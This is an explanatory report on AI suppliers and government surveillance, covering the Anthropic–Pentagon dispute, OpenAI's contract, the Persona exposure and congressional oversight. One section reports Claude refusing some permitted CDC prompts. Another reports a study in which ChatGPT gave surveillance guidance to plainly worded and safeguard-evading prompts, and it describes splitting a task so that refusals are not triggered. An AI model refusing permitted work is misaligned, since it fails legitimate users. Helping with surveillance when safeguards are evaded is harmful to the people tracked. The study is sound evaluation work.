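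The government also had practical objections. A senior official told Axios that both of Anthropic's categories contained considerable grey area, and that the military couldn't negotiate individual uses or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had once said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty by reserving control over lawful military uses.

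Anthropic accepts that the military makes military decisions. On surveillance, it argues that the law was written before AI could infer so much from lawfully obtained data. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, points out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", and do so for huge numbers of people. Every purchase could be lawful even if Congress had never considered what the combined records would reveal.

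Anthropic also argued that it knew where its product could fail. It told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended and wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Accused of wanting a veto, Anthropic said its limits concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

Both sides accept that the Pentagon can choose another supplier. The Pentagon's argument is strongest where Congress has decided what the military may do. Congress hasn't decided this for data the military buys, so "lawful" includes practices that legislators have debated but neither approved nor banned.

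Anthropic's approach has a different weakness. Its contract can't bind another company's customers, so a limit on surveillance protects the public only if the agency can't get the same capability elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

Karp told Mathews he was "totally in favor" of limits on how domestic agencies use AI, and suggested that technology companies agree on them together. But he wanted the Pentagon to have wide freedom, arguing that China, Russia and Iran would build such tools anyway. Separating domestic from military agencies works less well for bought data, since a military agency can also buy records about Americans.

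### The reported break over bought data

On 27 February, the day of the deadline, the two sides seemed close to agreement. According to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which summarises reporting by the New York Times and the Atlantic, the Pentagon was ready to remove phrases such as "as appropriate", which Anthropic saw as loopholes. But Michael reportedly wanted permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data on Americans, including location data and browsing histories.

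Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in return for a binding guarantee that commercial data on Americans would be off limits. The Pentagon refused. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* gives a similar account and includes financial information bought from data brokers among the data Anthropic wanted to exclude.

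Others describe the Pentagon's intentions differently. Karp, who said he had spoken to all parties, told Mathews that "there was never a sense that these products would be used domestically". Michael wrote that the department "does not engage in any unlawful domestic surveillance". His statement doesn't address legal surveillance, which was the main concern.

The court quotes emails that document Anthropic's worry about surveillance law. The Pentagon's reported request is a claim from press accounts, but researchers may be able to check it against the draft contract language that the two sides exchanged by email. Those emails are in the court's administrative record.

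### OpenAI's agreement and its revision

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the evening of 27 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The company accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but kept control of its technical safeguards. It said Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

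OpenAI's original contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Axios pointed out that this didn't explicitly cover publicly available information, the issue over which Anthropic's talks had broken down. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the military could use such information only for authorised national-security missions. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, later acknowledged that the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered".

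On 2 March, OpenAI published additional language prohibiting deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI also said Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services.

The new language is close to what Anthropic reportedly asked for and the Pentagon refused three days earlier. It may still leave room for disagreement, because it covers only "deliberate" tracking and "intentional" use. For example, analysts might search a broker's file of phone locations for foreign agents when most of the phones belong to Americans. OpenAI could call that surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon could reply that it was deliberately tracking only the foreign agents.

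OpenAI says that later changes in law or policy won't weaken its protections, because the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. In the published clauses, however, only the directive on autonomous weapons has a version date. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) reports that the two sides hadn't signed the revision by 3 March, so the final wording may differ from the published text. The full contract would show any differences, and might also show whether the other rules are fixed as they stand today.

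The agreement covers the Pentagon, so it doesn't restrict what ICE can do with OpenAI's models.

### The supply-chain designation and the courts

About an hour before the 27 February deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Later that day, Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never before given a US company. He also barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban would have stopped Amazon from renting servers to Anthropic, in which it had invested billions.

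Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth had used two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, and the company challenged them in separate courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Temporarily blocked the designation under the first law |
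| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the second law during the case |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Struck down the first designation, and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the second designation by 2–1 |
| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

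In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. By August, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI, so its only remaining reason was that it couldn't trust the company.

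The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

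Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reverses her position, probably by leaving out the word "not", so the opinion itself is the safer source to quote.

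The rulings differ partly because they involve different laws, but the courts also disagreed about whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The D.C. ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain. Lin's ruling was still in effect on 25 September, so other agencies and military contractors could work with Anthropic on anything that the surviving designation didn't cover.

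Anthropic argued in its rehearing request that the D.C. decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

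### What a supplier can see

A contractual limit is hard to enforce if the supplier can't tell when a customer breaks it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the system can't intervene.

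Anthropic also can't change or shut down a model after delivering it. This was a good answer to the government's fear of sabotage, but it means the Pentagon could break the surveillance limit without Anthropic knowing.

The senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked someone at Palantir whether the military used Claude in its January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with partners beyond routine technical matters. If the official is right, Anthropic had to ask Palantir because it couldn't check for itself.

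In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The Israeli military said that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data.

Microsoft reviewed the allegations and said in September that it had found evidence for parts of the reporting, including that the Israeli defence ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. It disabled some storage and AI services for one unit but kept other Israeli contracts, including cybersecurity work. Microsoft said its reviewers had relied on business records, such as accounts and emails, and had not opened the customer's files. Its president, Brad Smith, acknowledged that the journalists had information Microsoft couldn't get, partly because of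 its privacy commitments to customers.

| Supplier and customer | What the supplier can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Neither prompts nor risk scores | Rely on the contract; it can't shut down a delivered model |
| OpenAI and the Pentagon | According to OpenAI, enough to verify its limits through automated checks and security-cleared staff | Update its safeguards or end the contract |
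| Microsoft and the Israeli defence ministry | Business records, such as how much storage a customer uses | Disable services |

Microsoft could act because it ran the servers, but it acted only after journalists published their findings. Its decision didn't remove any copies the unit might have moved elsewhere.

OpenAI says its cloud-only arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its limits. The arrangement probably gives OpenAI more control than Anthropic had, but outsiders can't inspect checks on classified work. Automated checks might also miss the purpose of a request. A prompt to match two lists may look the same whether the lists contain six suspects or every phone in a city.

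### Whether models refuse surveillance requests

A supplier can also train its models to refuse certain tasks, which works even if nobody monitors their use. But a model may also refuse tasks it should perform. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but the government later cited the incident in court.

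*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, October 2026) found that ChatGPT often helped with surveillance requests. The study used 110 requests in seven categories, including planning surveillance infrastructure, profiling individuals and writing code. Half were worded plainly, and the other half were worded to get around safeguards. Anthropic's Claude helped draft the requests. The researchers entered all of them on ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026 and reviewed every response by hand.

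ChatGPT gave substantive surveillance guidance for 33 of 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of 55 requests designed to get around its safeguards (73%). Some responses included a refusal but still provided detailed instructions or working code, so counting only stated refusals would have overstated ChatGPT's safety.

These rates apply only to the chosen requests and don't show how often ChatGPT would help with surveillance in general. The researchers used trial runs to find wording that worked, which probably raised the rate for the second group. The two groups also covered different tasks, so the 13-point difference doesn't measure how much the wording helped. Some requests, such as one for a facial recognition system with several cameras, could have come from someone doing ordinary technical work, so helping with them was not necessarily a failure.

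The study tested a consumer chatbot, and government versions can have different safeguards. A model inside an agency's software may also receive less information about how its output will be used. If the software sends it one document at a time with an instruction to extract only the address, little in the request would trigger a refusal, even if the agency is building a map of everyone it might detain.

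## Testing a claimed link: Persona, OpenAI and the US government

OpenAI uses Persona to check some users' age or identity. On 16 February 2026, three security researchers known as celeste, MDL and Dziurwa published a report on Persona. Its title accused OpenAI, Persona and the US government of building an "identity surveillance machine that files reports on you to the feds".

Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied by email, and celeste (2026) published the whole exchange in *the watchers, pt. 2*. Song also posted emails on X, which PiunikaWeb (2026) transcribed. The two versions match closely, so there is little doubt about what Song wrote, though this doesn't show that his statements are true. celeste's copy dates the first email to 4:10 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, while Persona's timeline has 7:10 p.m. the evening before. That nine-hour gap matches the time difference between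 California and central Europe, so celeste's copy probably has the wrong time zone.

### What the researchers found

The researchers were looking for a way around the age checks on Discord, a chat platform that had briefly tested Persona in Britain. Using public search tools and files that any browser could download, they found:

- 2,456 source files, 53 megabytes in all, on a Persona server with "gov" in its address;
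- code for 269 kinds of check, including searches of death records and comparisons of selfies with photographs of public figures;
- forms for filing suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, and similar reports with its Canadian counterpart, FINTRAC;
- a host named openai-watchlistdb, with public certificate records going back 27 months;
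- the name "onyx" on the exposed server, which is also the name of a surveillance tool that ICE bought from the company Fivecast for $4.2 million.

The researchers claimed less in their report than its title suggested. According to *OpenAI Non-Announcement* (2026), a forum post with an AI-written summary of the report, they had not confirmed any transfer of data from OpenAI's screening to government reports. celeste also told Song that, according to the report, the code contained no references to ICE or Fivecast.

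Some news coverage left out these limits. DL News' *OpenAI KYC provider accused of sharing users’ crypto addresses with federal agencies* attributed to the researchers the claim that users' information "is sent directly to government agencies". An outside security researcher known as Tanuki42 told DL News that the research appeared credible, the domains existed and Persona very likely hosted them. But Tanuki42 said it was still unclear who used the platform and for what.

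### What source maps can show

Developers write a website's code in readable form, and a build tool compresses it before release. A source map links the compressed code to the original so that developers can find errors. It can also contain a full copy of the original code, as Persona's did. In a report excerpt that Giacomo posted on a mailing list, the researchers describe reading the files directly from the maps.

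Source maps are good evidence of what an interface can do. Persona's contained a "Send to FinCEN" button, so the product lets some customers file reports. The code doesn't show which customers have the button or whether anyone has pressed it. Persona's director of security, Harris (2026), explains in *Post-incident review* that source maps cover only the frontend, the part of a website that runs in a browser. They reveal nothing directly about the company's databases or servers.

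Song's main reply was that the exposed code covers every feature Persona offers, while each customer turns on only some of them. Persona later told Malwarebytes that no customer uses all 269 checks. Companies often build software this way. celeste found the explanation plausible but couldn't verify it from outside.

The report had told ChatGPT users that their selfies were being compared with a database of politicians. Song said OpenAI doesn't use Persona's politician-screening product. The code shows only that the feature exists. OpenAI's settings in Persona would show whether the company had turned it on.

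The security risk was probably small. ZAP, an open-source security scanner, rates exposed source maps as low risk but valuable for finding hidden parts of a site. Harris says the code contained no passwords, keys or customer data. But celeste asked about a code comment on encryption keys that mentioned "depending on obfuscation", and Song did not say whether security assessors had reviewed it.

### What certificate logs can show

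A website needs a digital certificate to offer encrypted connections. The organisations that issue certificates, called certificate authorities, record them in public logs that only allow additions, according to ct-radar, a search tool for the logs. Anyone can look up a host name and see the start dates of its certificates.

The records for openai-watchlistdb begin in November 2023, about 18 months before OpenAI announced identity checks. Persona renewed the certificate every 60 to 90 days, which implies roughly nine to fourteen certificates over 27 months. These renewals are strong evidence that Persona maintained a host with that name. But renewals are often automatic, so they don't show how much OpenAI used the host or what data OpenAI sent.

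L33tz reports in *Hackers Expose Age-Verification Software Powering Surveillance Web* that the researchers suggested OpenAI might have created a watchlist of its own users. They relied heavily on the name "watchlistdb". Song said the host ran a separate copy of Persona's sanctions-screening product for OpenAI. According to Song, this copy compared a user's name, birth date and country with public sanctions and warning lists, contained no code for processing faces, and stored none of the data.

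If Song is right, the government publishes a list and Persona checks users against it, so the government doesn't have to learn who the users are. celeste couldn't check this, because a server's certificate history can be the same whether or not the server stores data.

Song's claim that the service stored nothing applies only to that service. The service returned possible matches to OpenAI, which could have kept them. Persona's identity checks can also involve storing data, and Song said the limit was one year for OpenAI and three years for any customer.

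Song also wrote that more than 99% of matches are false when Persona screens people against lists of politicians and sanctions targets, and that 20 watchlist entries cause over 40% of the false matches. People who share a name with someone on a list can therefore face repeated delays when they open financial accounts. Song did not say how many OpenAI users had been wrongly matched or what OpenAI did about them.

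### Did Persona report ChatGPT users?

Song denied that any data Persona processed for OpenAI went to FinCEN or FINTRAC through Persona. He said the filing tools are for financial institutions, which must use their own credentials, and that Persona has none. This explanation for the code is reasonable because banks have to report suspicious transactions and often buy software to do so.

The "intelligence programme codenames" in the FINTRAC form refer to two Canadian programmes. Project Legion targets money laundering through illegal cannabis sales, and Project Shadow targets child sexual abuse material. celeste published a signed statement from Song that mentioned the programmes, but not the emails that explained them, and some readers took the statement as confirmation of a US government link. celeste later called this "my mistake".

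Song's denial covers only reports sent through Persona, not anything OpenAI might have sent by another route or data that police might have obtained with a court order. No evidence here shows that either happened. celeste asked whether law enforcement could get data about rejected users, and Song didn't answer.

Suspicious activity reports are confidential by law, so a public-records request is unlikely to settle the matter. An independent auditor could check OpenAI's settings and Persona's transmission logs. OpenAI did not immediately respond to DL News, so the detailed account of its screening comes from Persona, its supplier.

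### What FedRAMP status can show

Persona's FedRAMP status doesn't show that any agency uses the service. The FedRAMP marketplace separately lists the number of letters from agencies authorising a service's use. Those letters are better evidence of government customers. Persona received authorisation at the Moderate level in April 2026 but still had no official federal agency customers in June, according to FedTech's *Why Pivot To Serve the Federal Government, and Why Now?* (2026).

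Persona's own statements about its status conflicted:

| Date | Statement |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | Persona announces that it is authorised at the Low level and "Ready" at Moderate |
| February 2026 | Song writes that Persona is "working through the FedRAMP process" |
| 24 February 2026 | Harris writes that Persona is "pursuing FedRAMP authorization", but also mentions its "FedRAMP-validated" environment |
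| 10 April 2026 | Persona receives Moderate authorisation |

The first announcement is Chang (2025), *Persona’s FedRAMP® Authorized status expands fraud prevention and identity verification options*. Persona updated that page in April 2026, so an archived copy would be better evidence of the original wording. Song and Harris probably meant Moderate authorisation, but neither said so. Someone who read only their statements could conclude that Persona had no authorisation at all.

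Persona had an authorised service, as the researchers said, but the exposed server was not necessarily part of it. Song said the server belonged to a new system that assessors had not evaluated, and Harris said it was isolated from the assessed one. The assessment documents should list the systems they cover.

FedRAMP has changed its labels, so a search may need both old and new terms. Persona's Moderate status, for example, is now called "Class C". *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Perplexity became the first company to get Class C certification through the full version of FedRAMP's faster 20x process. Persona had qualified earlier through a pilot.

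### Checking for government customers

Song told celeste that federal contracts are public and that anyone could confirm Persona had none. L33tz also found no sign of any. A search today should include the reseller Carahsoft, which offers Persona through its own government contracts.

A company without federal contracts can still have government customers. Persona lists 11 US states that it serves, including California and New York. Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, wrote that Song denied ties to "the government". That is broader than what Song wrote in his emails to celeste, which was that Persona didn't work with any *federal* agency.

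Persona's plans have also changed. In February, Song said its potential federal contracts were entirely for securing employees' accounts. Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, said they didn't include ICE or any other part of DHS. By June, Persona was discussing public-facing uses with several agencies, including identity checks for benefits, according to FedTech. It also saw an opportunity to help the IRS verify people whose tax returns look suspicious. The February statements may have been true at the time, but they no longer describe what Persona wants to sell.

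### Onyx and Palantir

Song said a colleague had named Onyx after a favourite Pokémon. Harris identified the Pokémon as Onix, which is made of boulders, and said the name suited a system of several connected computers. Song sent screenshots of a work ticket and internal messages, but celeste pointed out that staff could have created the ticket after the server appeared. The ticket's full edit history would be stronger evidence.

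The evidence for a connection to ICE's tool is weaker still. Fivecast's product and Persona's server were both called Onyx, but the researchers found nothing in the code to link them. Certificate logs date Persona's server to 4 February, which is consistent with Persona's timeline but doesn't explain the name.

Persona was suspected of a link to Palantir because its investors include Thiel's Founders Fund. PC Gamer's *Security researchers claim Persona, the provider behind Discord's UK age verification 'experiment'* moved quickly from the fund to Thiel and then to Palantir's deportation work. celeste went further and told Song that he had "palantir in your investors", which was wrong because Founders Fund and Palantir are different organisations.

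Kim said Thiel has no board seat or role at Persona, and that Persona and Palantir share no board members and have no business relationship, according to Biometric Update's *Persona pushes back against fears its age assurance tech isn’t secure*. Dataconomy reports that Persona also says investors can't access raw customer data. Later, celeste agreed that an investment from Founders Fund doesn't give Palantir access to Persona's systems. It is accurate to say that Persona has funding from Founders Fund, a venture firm co-founded by Thiel, who also co-founded Palantir.

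### From a government endpoint to a Google Cloud one

L33tz and PC Gamer both said the exposed files were on a US government-authorised server. The server's address ended in ".com", not in ".gov", which is reserved for government bodies. Anyone can register a ".com" address with "gov" in it, so the address doesn't show that the government ran the server.

Fortune's headline now calls the server a "Google Cloud endpoint", but the text of Gioino's article still calls it a "U.S. government-authorized endpoint". This suggests that Fortune changed the headline after publication, which an archived copy could confirm. The newer wording describes the hosting more accurately but doesn't rule out a government purpose, because Persona also hosts its public-sector product on Google Cloud, according to *Persona attains FedRAMP® Moderate Authorization status* (Kozyra, 2026).

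Other outlets corrected their stories too. Malwarebytes' *[updated] Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026) has a note from March with Persona's corrections, but the original description of a government-authorised server remains below it. HotHardware's *Discord Concludes Persona Age Check Pilot As UK Privacy Concerns Erupt (Updated)* originally had a headline saying Discord had dropped Persona after complaints. Discord said the trial had ended as planned. Anyone citing these stories should check for updates and give the date of the version they used.

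### Which questions Persona answered

The original report had 18 questions for Persona. After the emails, celeste counted six as answered, three as partly answered and nine as unanswered. "Answered" means that Song replied, whether or not anyone verified the reply.

Song was most open about OpenAI's sanctions screening. He didn't explain what makes a face "suspicious" to Persona's software, what its experimental models do with selfies and identity documents, or how often its checks for fake selfies wrongly recommend rejection. He also didn't say whether users know that the software can compare their faces with those of public figures. These questions apply to customers of other companies as well as ChatGPT users.

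OpenAI and Persona also use each other's products. The exposed code included an OpenAI-powered assistant for staff who review cases. Song described it as a productivity tool but didn't say whether it could read personal data, face-match results or drafts of reports to FinCEN.

Song promised more answers. Harris said Persona would update its review when celeste published a third part, but the review was last updated on 25 February and doesn't link to one.

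### Grading the claims

| Claim | Grade | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Persona left source files readable online | Documented by the files and Persona's admission | Already settled |
| The exposed server had passed a FedRAMP assessment | Inferred from its address and Persona's status; Persona denies it | The assessment's list of covered systems |
| Persona's software can file reports with FinCEN | Documented in the code and confirmed by Song | Already settled |
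| Persona reported OpenAI users to FinCEN | Inferred from the filing code; Song denies it | An audit of OpenAI's settings and Persona's transmission logs |
| Persona set up a watchlist host for OpenAI by November 2023 | Documented in certificate logs; Song confirms its purpose | Already settled |
| The host stored a watchlist of OpenAI's users | Inferred from its name; Song denies it | An audit of its code and storage |
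| The host compared only three details and stored nothing | Asserted by Song | The same audit |
| OpenAI users went through all 269 checks | Inferred from the code; Persona denies it | OpenAI's settings in Persona |
| Persona had no federal contracts in February 2026 | Asserted by Song; L33tz found none | Spending data, including resellers' orders |
| Onyx was connected to ICE's tool | Inferred from the name; Persona denies it | A contract or shared code |
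| Onyx was named after a Pokémon | Asserted by Song; screenshots unverified | The ticket's full edit history |
| Founders Fund invested in Persona | Documented; Persona confirms it | Already settled, though a share register would show the size |
| Persona works with Palantir | Inferred from their investors; Persona denies it | A contract, invoice or data-sharing agreement |

Song's replies are unverified, but they are more convincing than the accusation that Persona reported ChatGPT users, because they explain the filing code and the watchlist host without a secret transfer of data. Some are also specific enough to disprove. For example, if the watchlist host's code became public, anyone could check whether it processes faces.

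### The threats to Persona's staff

The original report had a section titled "BETRAYAL" that named Persona employees, some of whom the researchers had identified from comments in the code. Song told celeste that those named included interns and new graduates, and that they were receiving violent threats from people who believed they worked with Palantir and ICE. He asked celeste to name him and other leaders instead.

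A name in a code comment can show that someone worked on a feature, but not that they chose the company's customers or knew how those customers would use the feature. The threats therefore rested on two weak inferences, one about what Persona did and one about what its junior staff had decided.

celeste condemned the threats and removed the names within about two days of publication, but didn't add the executives because their consent was unverified. Song said the removal had greatly reduced his colleagues' fear. By then, according to celeste, other sites had already archived the list.

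## Who can check these systems, and what they have found

The researchers who examined Persona could read its code, but not its transmission logs or OpenAI's settings. Outsiders who study ELITE or Webloc have the same problem, because a company or an agency holds the most useful records. Several bodies can demand some of those records, but their powers differ widely.

| Body | What it can compel | Speed | What it publishes | Remedy |
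|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | Documents and testimony from agencies and companies | Weeks with cooperation, years without it | Whatever the majority chooses | Laws, spending limits, contempt |
| Inspector general | Its own agency's records, and documents from contractors | Often years | Reports, sometimes redacted | Recommendations, referrals to prosecutors |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor | Agency records | Often a year or more | Most of its reports | Recommendations |
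| Court | Documents and sworn testimony | Days for an emergency order, years for a final ruling | Rulings and most filings | Binding orders |
| European privacy regulator | Company records, and often police records | Months or years | Decisions | Fines, orders to stop or delete |
| Shareholders | Very little | One regular vote a year | Vote totals, letters | Votes, selling shares |
| Agency staff with access to the vendor's audit logs | Whatever the system recorded | Immediate | Usually nothing | Discipline, closed accounts |

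### Why officials can ignore a minority's letter

The 33 lawmakers who signed the April letter from Rep. Goldman's office (2026) were all Democrats, then the minority in both houses. They gave DHS and ICE ten days to answer 11 requests. They asked how many officials could use ELITE, whether DHS had collected data on people peacefully watching or protesting its operations, and whether it had ever assessed its Palantir systems. If DHS had never assessed them, the lawmakers asked it to commit to an internal audit within 90 days.

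The lawmakers also asked for a list of every database DHS uses for immigration enforcement, partly because of what officials had told Congress. ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told senators in February that "we don't have a database". In March Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, denied that DHS was creating a database of protesters. Both answers could be accurate if ICE keeps no separate list of protesters but stores their details in a general case system. The requested list would help show whether ICE does this.

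On 7 May, Rep. Goldman said that DHS and ICE had "refused to provide transparency" despite his requests, according to his office's *Rep. Goldman Rallies With Immigration Advocates Against Palantir’s Mass Surveillance Practices* (2026). He didn't say whether they had sent a refusal or just not answered. Neither agency appears to have published a reply.

The agencies could ignore the letter because individual members of Congress have no general power to compel an answer. The House and Senate give that power to committees, which the majority controls. In 2017, the Justice Department advised that agencies could treat requests from individual members, including the senior minority member of a committee, as voluntary. A little-used law lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five of its Senate counterpart, request information from an agency. Courts have not settled whether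 they can enforce this law, because a case that reached the Supreme Court ended in 2023 without a ruling.

A minority can also hold a "shadow hearing", an unofficial session that it cannot force anyone to attend. On 10 June, Hamadanchy (2026), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, testified at one about surveillance. In July, Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, opened a hearing on ICE's technology suppliers by criticising Palantir, Clearview AI and Flock Safety, which makes licence plate cameras.

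At that hearing, Unzueta (2026), the political director of Mijente, testified that Palantir had received more than $1.8 billion in federal contracts since 2025. That total counts the DHS agreement at its $1 billion ceiling, but DHS had committed only about a tenth of that by late May. A committee with the power to summon DHS's buying officials could have asked them for the current figure.

### What subpoena power adds

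Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Their committees can then issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testify.

An agency can still resist a subpoena. A committee that wants someone prosecuted for contempt depends on the Justice Department, which answers to the president. The committee can sue instead, but that is slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he didn't testify until June 2021.

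Congressional committees can get information from companies more easily than from agencies, because companies can't claim executive privilege (the president's right to keep some communications secret) and have reputations and future contracts to protect. A committee may therefore learn how DHS uses Palantir's software sooner by asking Palantir than by asking DHS.

In late November, Ramirez and 26 other House Democrats wrote to 12 of DHS's technology suppliers, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Group of House Dems Demand Answers From Tech Companies*. The recipients include Palantir, Clearview AI, Penlink, LexisNexis, NEC, Flock Safety, and two companies that sell tools for extracting data from phones, Cellebrite and Magnet Forensics. The lawmakers asked how DHS uses the companies' products. They said they were concerned that the department was tracking immigrants and analysing data on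 people engaged in protected speech and protest.

The November letter had no more legal force than the April one, but the companies have more reason to answer it. Ramirez is seeking to lead a House subcommittee on homeland security oversight, and if she gets the post, in a few months she could subpoena companies that ignore her now. As of early December, none of the 12 companies appears to have replied publicly.

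Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, wrote to the new homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, the day after the election. In the letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), he accused DHS of a "repeated refusal to cooperate". He renewed every request from the previous two years, with a deadline of 2 December, and demanded written assurance that DHS would not destroy records. The renewal may not cover Goldman's letter, which the members sent in their own names. DHS does not appear to have responded publicly.

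Democrats plan to investigate subjects ranging from ICE's rapid expansion to staff cuts at the federal cybersecurity agency, according to Federal News Network's *DHS to face aggressive investigations, oversight in next Congress* (2026). *Dems put Noem on notice* (Gibson, 2026) reports that they also want to question Noem, whom Trump fired in March, and others responsible for the deportation campaign.

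The committees will have to divide their time between surveillance and other subjects. Hendrix and Jackson's tracker has ten categories, one of which covers surveillance along with DHS and ICE, and its latest entries in November were mostly about the chipmaker Nvidia. Robert Garcia, who is expected to chair the House Oversight Committee, sent his first letters to 12 people close to Trump, ahead of investigations into the administration and the Trump family's business dealings, according to CBS News' *Top Oversight Democrat sends letters to 12 people close to Trump*.

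The White House has signalled that it will fight some requests. Its counsel, Will Scharf, told Garcia that the administration expected Congress to stay "within settled constitutional limits" and would "not be cowed by unlawful process" (Skinner, 2026, *House Oversight Committee takes stand against Trump*). Garcia answered that the committee "will not be deterred".

In *Can Democrats deliver on a promise to rein in ICE?*, Terpstra (2026) calls subpoenas the Democrats' strongest tool but notes that ICE's existing funding and Trump's veto power limit what they can do. Congress can normally put conditions on an agency's money, but a 2025 law already gave ICE tens of billions of dollars to spend over several years.

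### Inspectors general and auditors

An inspector general works inside an agency and can usually see its records without a subpoena, so the office is well suited to examining how staff use a system. For example, the DHS inspector general's 2023 report on location data drew on search records that the public couldn't see and on interviews with supervisors.

But inspectors general are slow, and they can't order an agency to change. According to Senator Wyden's office, four senators asked for that inquiry in October 2020. The report came out almost three years later. ICE later resumed buying location data. The homeland security secretary can also stop an investigation on certain grounds, including national security, but has to notify Congress.

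GAO is independent of the agencies it audits. It can compare what a system cost with what it achieved, and check whether the agency considered alternatives. It usually acts when a committee asks it to or a law requires it, so a change of majority in Congress can change what it examines.

GAO also hears complaints from companies that believe an agency awarded a contract unfairly, and normally decides them within 100 days. Only a company with a direct economic interest in the contract can complain, and it may choose not to if it hopes for other work from the same agency.

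Companies can also take such complaints to court. Palantir did so in 2016 and won a ruling that the Army had failed to consider commercial products properly before seeking to develop its own intelligence software. Competitors can use the same law to challenge an award to Palantir.

### What courts can force out

The Oregon case shows that a court can obtain much more information than lawmakers can by letter. An ICE officer answered questions about ELITE under oath in December 2025, four months before the lawmakers asked DHS to explain it. The officer compared it to Google Maps and said that "the app could say 100 percent, and it's wrong". The lawmakers quoted this testimony in their letter because they had nothing comparable from DHS.

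Courts can also order an agency to stop, as they did over the IRS and Medicaid data. But someone with a legal right to sue must first bring a case, and people rarely know that an agency has searched for their phone or address. Courts also rule on the dispute in front of them, so the Oregon court had to decide whether ICE's arrests were lawful but did not need to measure how often ELITE's addresses are wrong.

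### Germany's ruling on a whole method

On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set conditions for police use of software that searches and analyses many sources of data together. The Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a German litigation group, had organised a challenge to police laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg. Police in Hesse were using hessenDATA, a system based on Palantir's Gotham, thousands of times a year. Hamburg had a similar law but was not using such a system.

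The court accepted that analysing data can help police prevent serious crimes. But it found that the analysis can intrude on people's rights separately from the original collection, because software can combine lawfully held records to produce new knowledge about someone, even something close to a full profile. The analysis can also cover witnesses, victims and other people who gave police no reason to suspect them.

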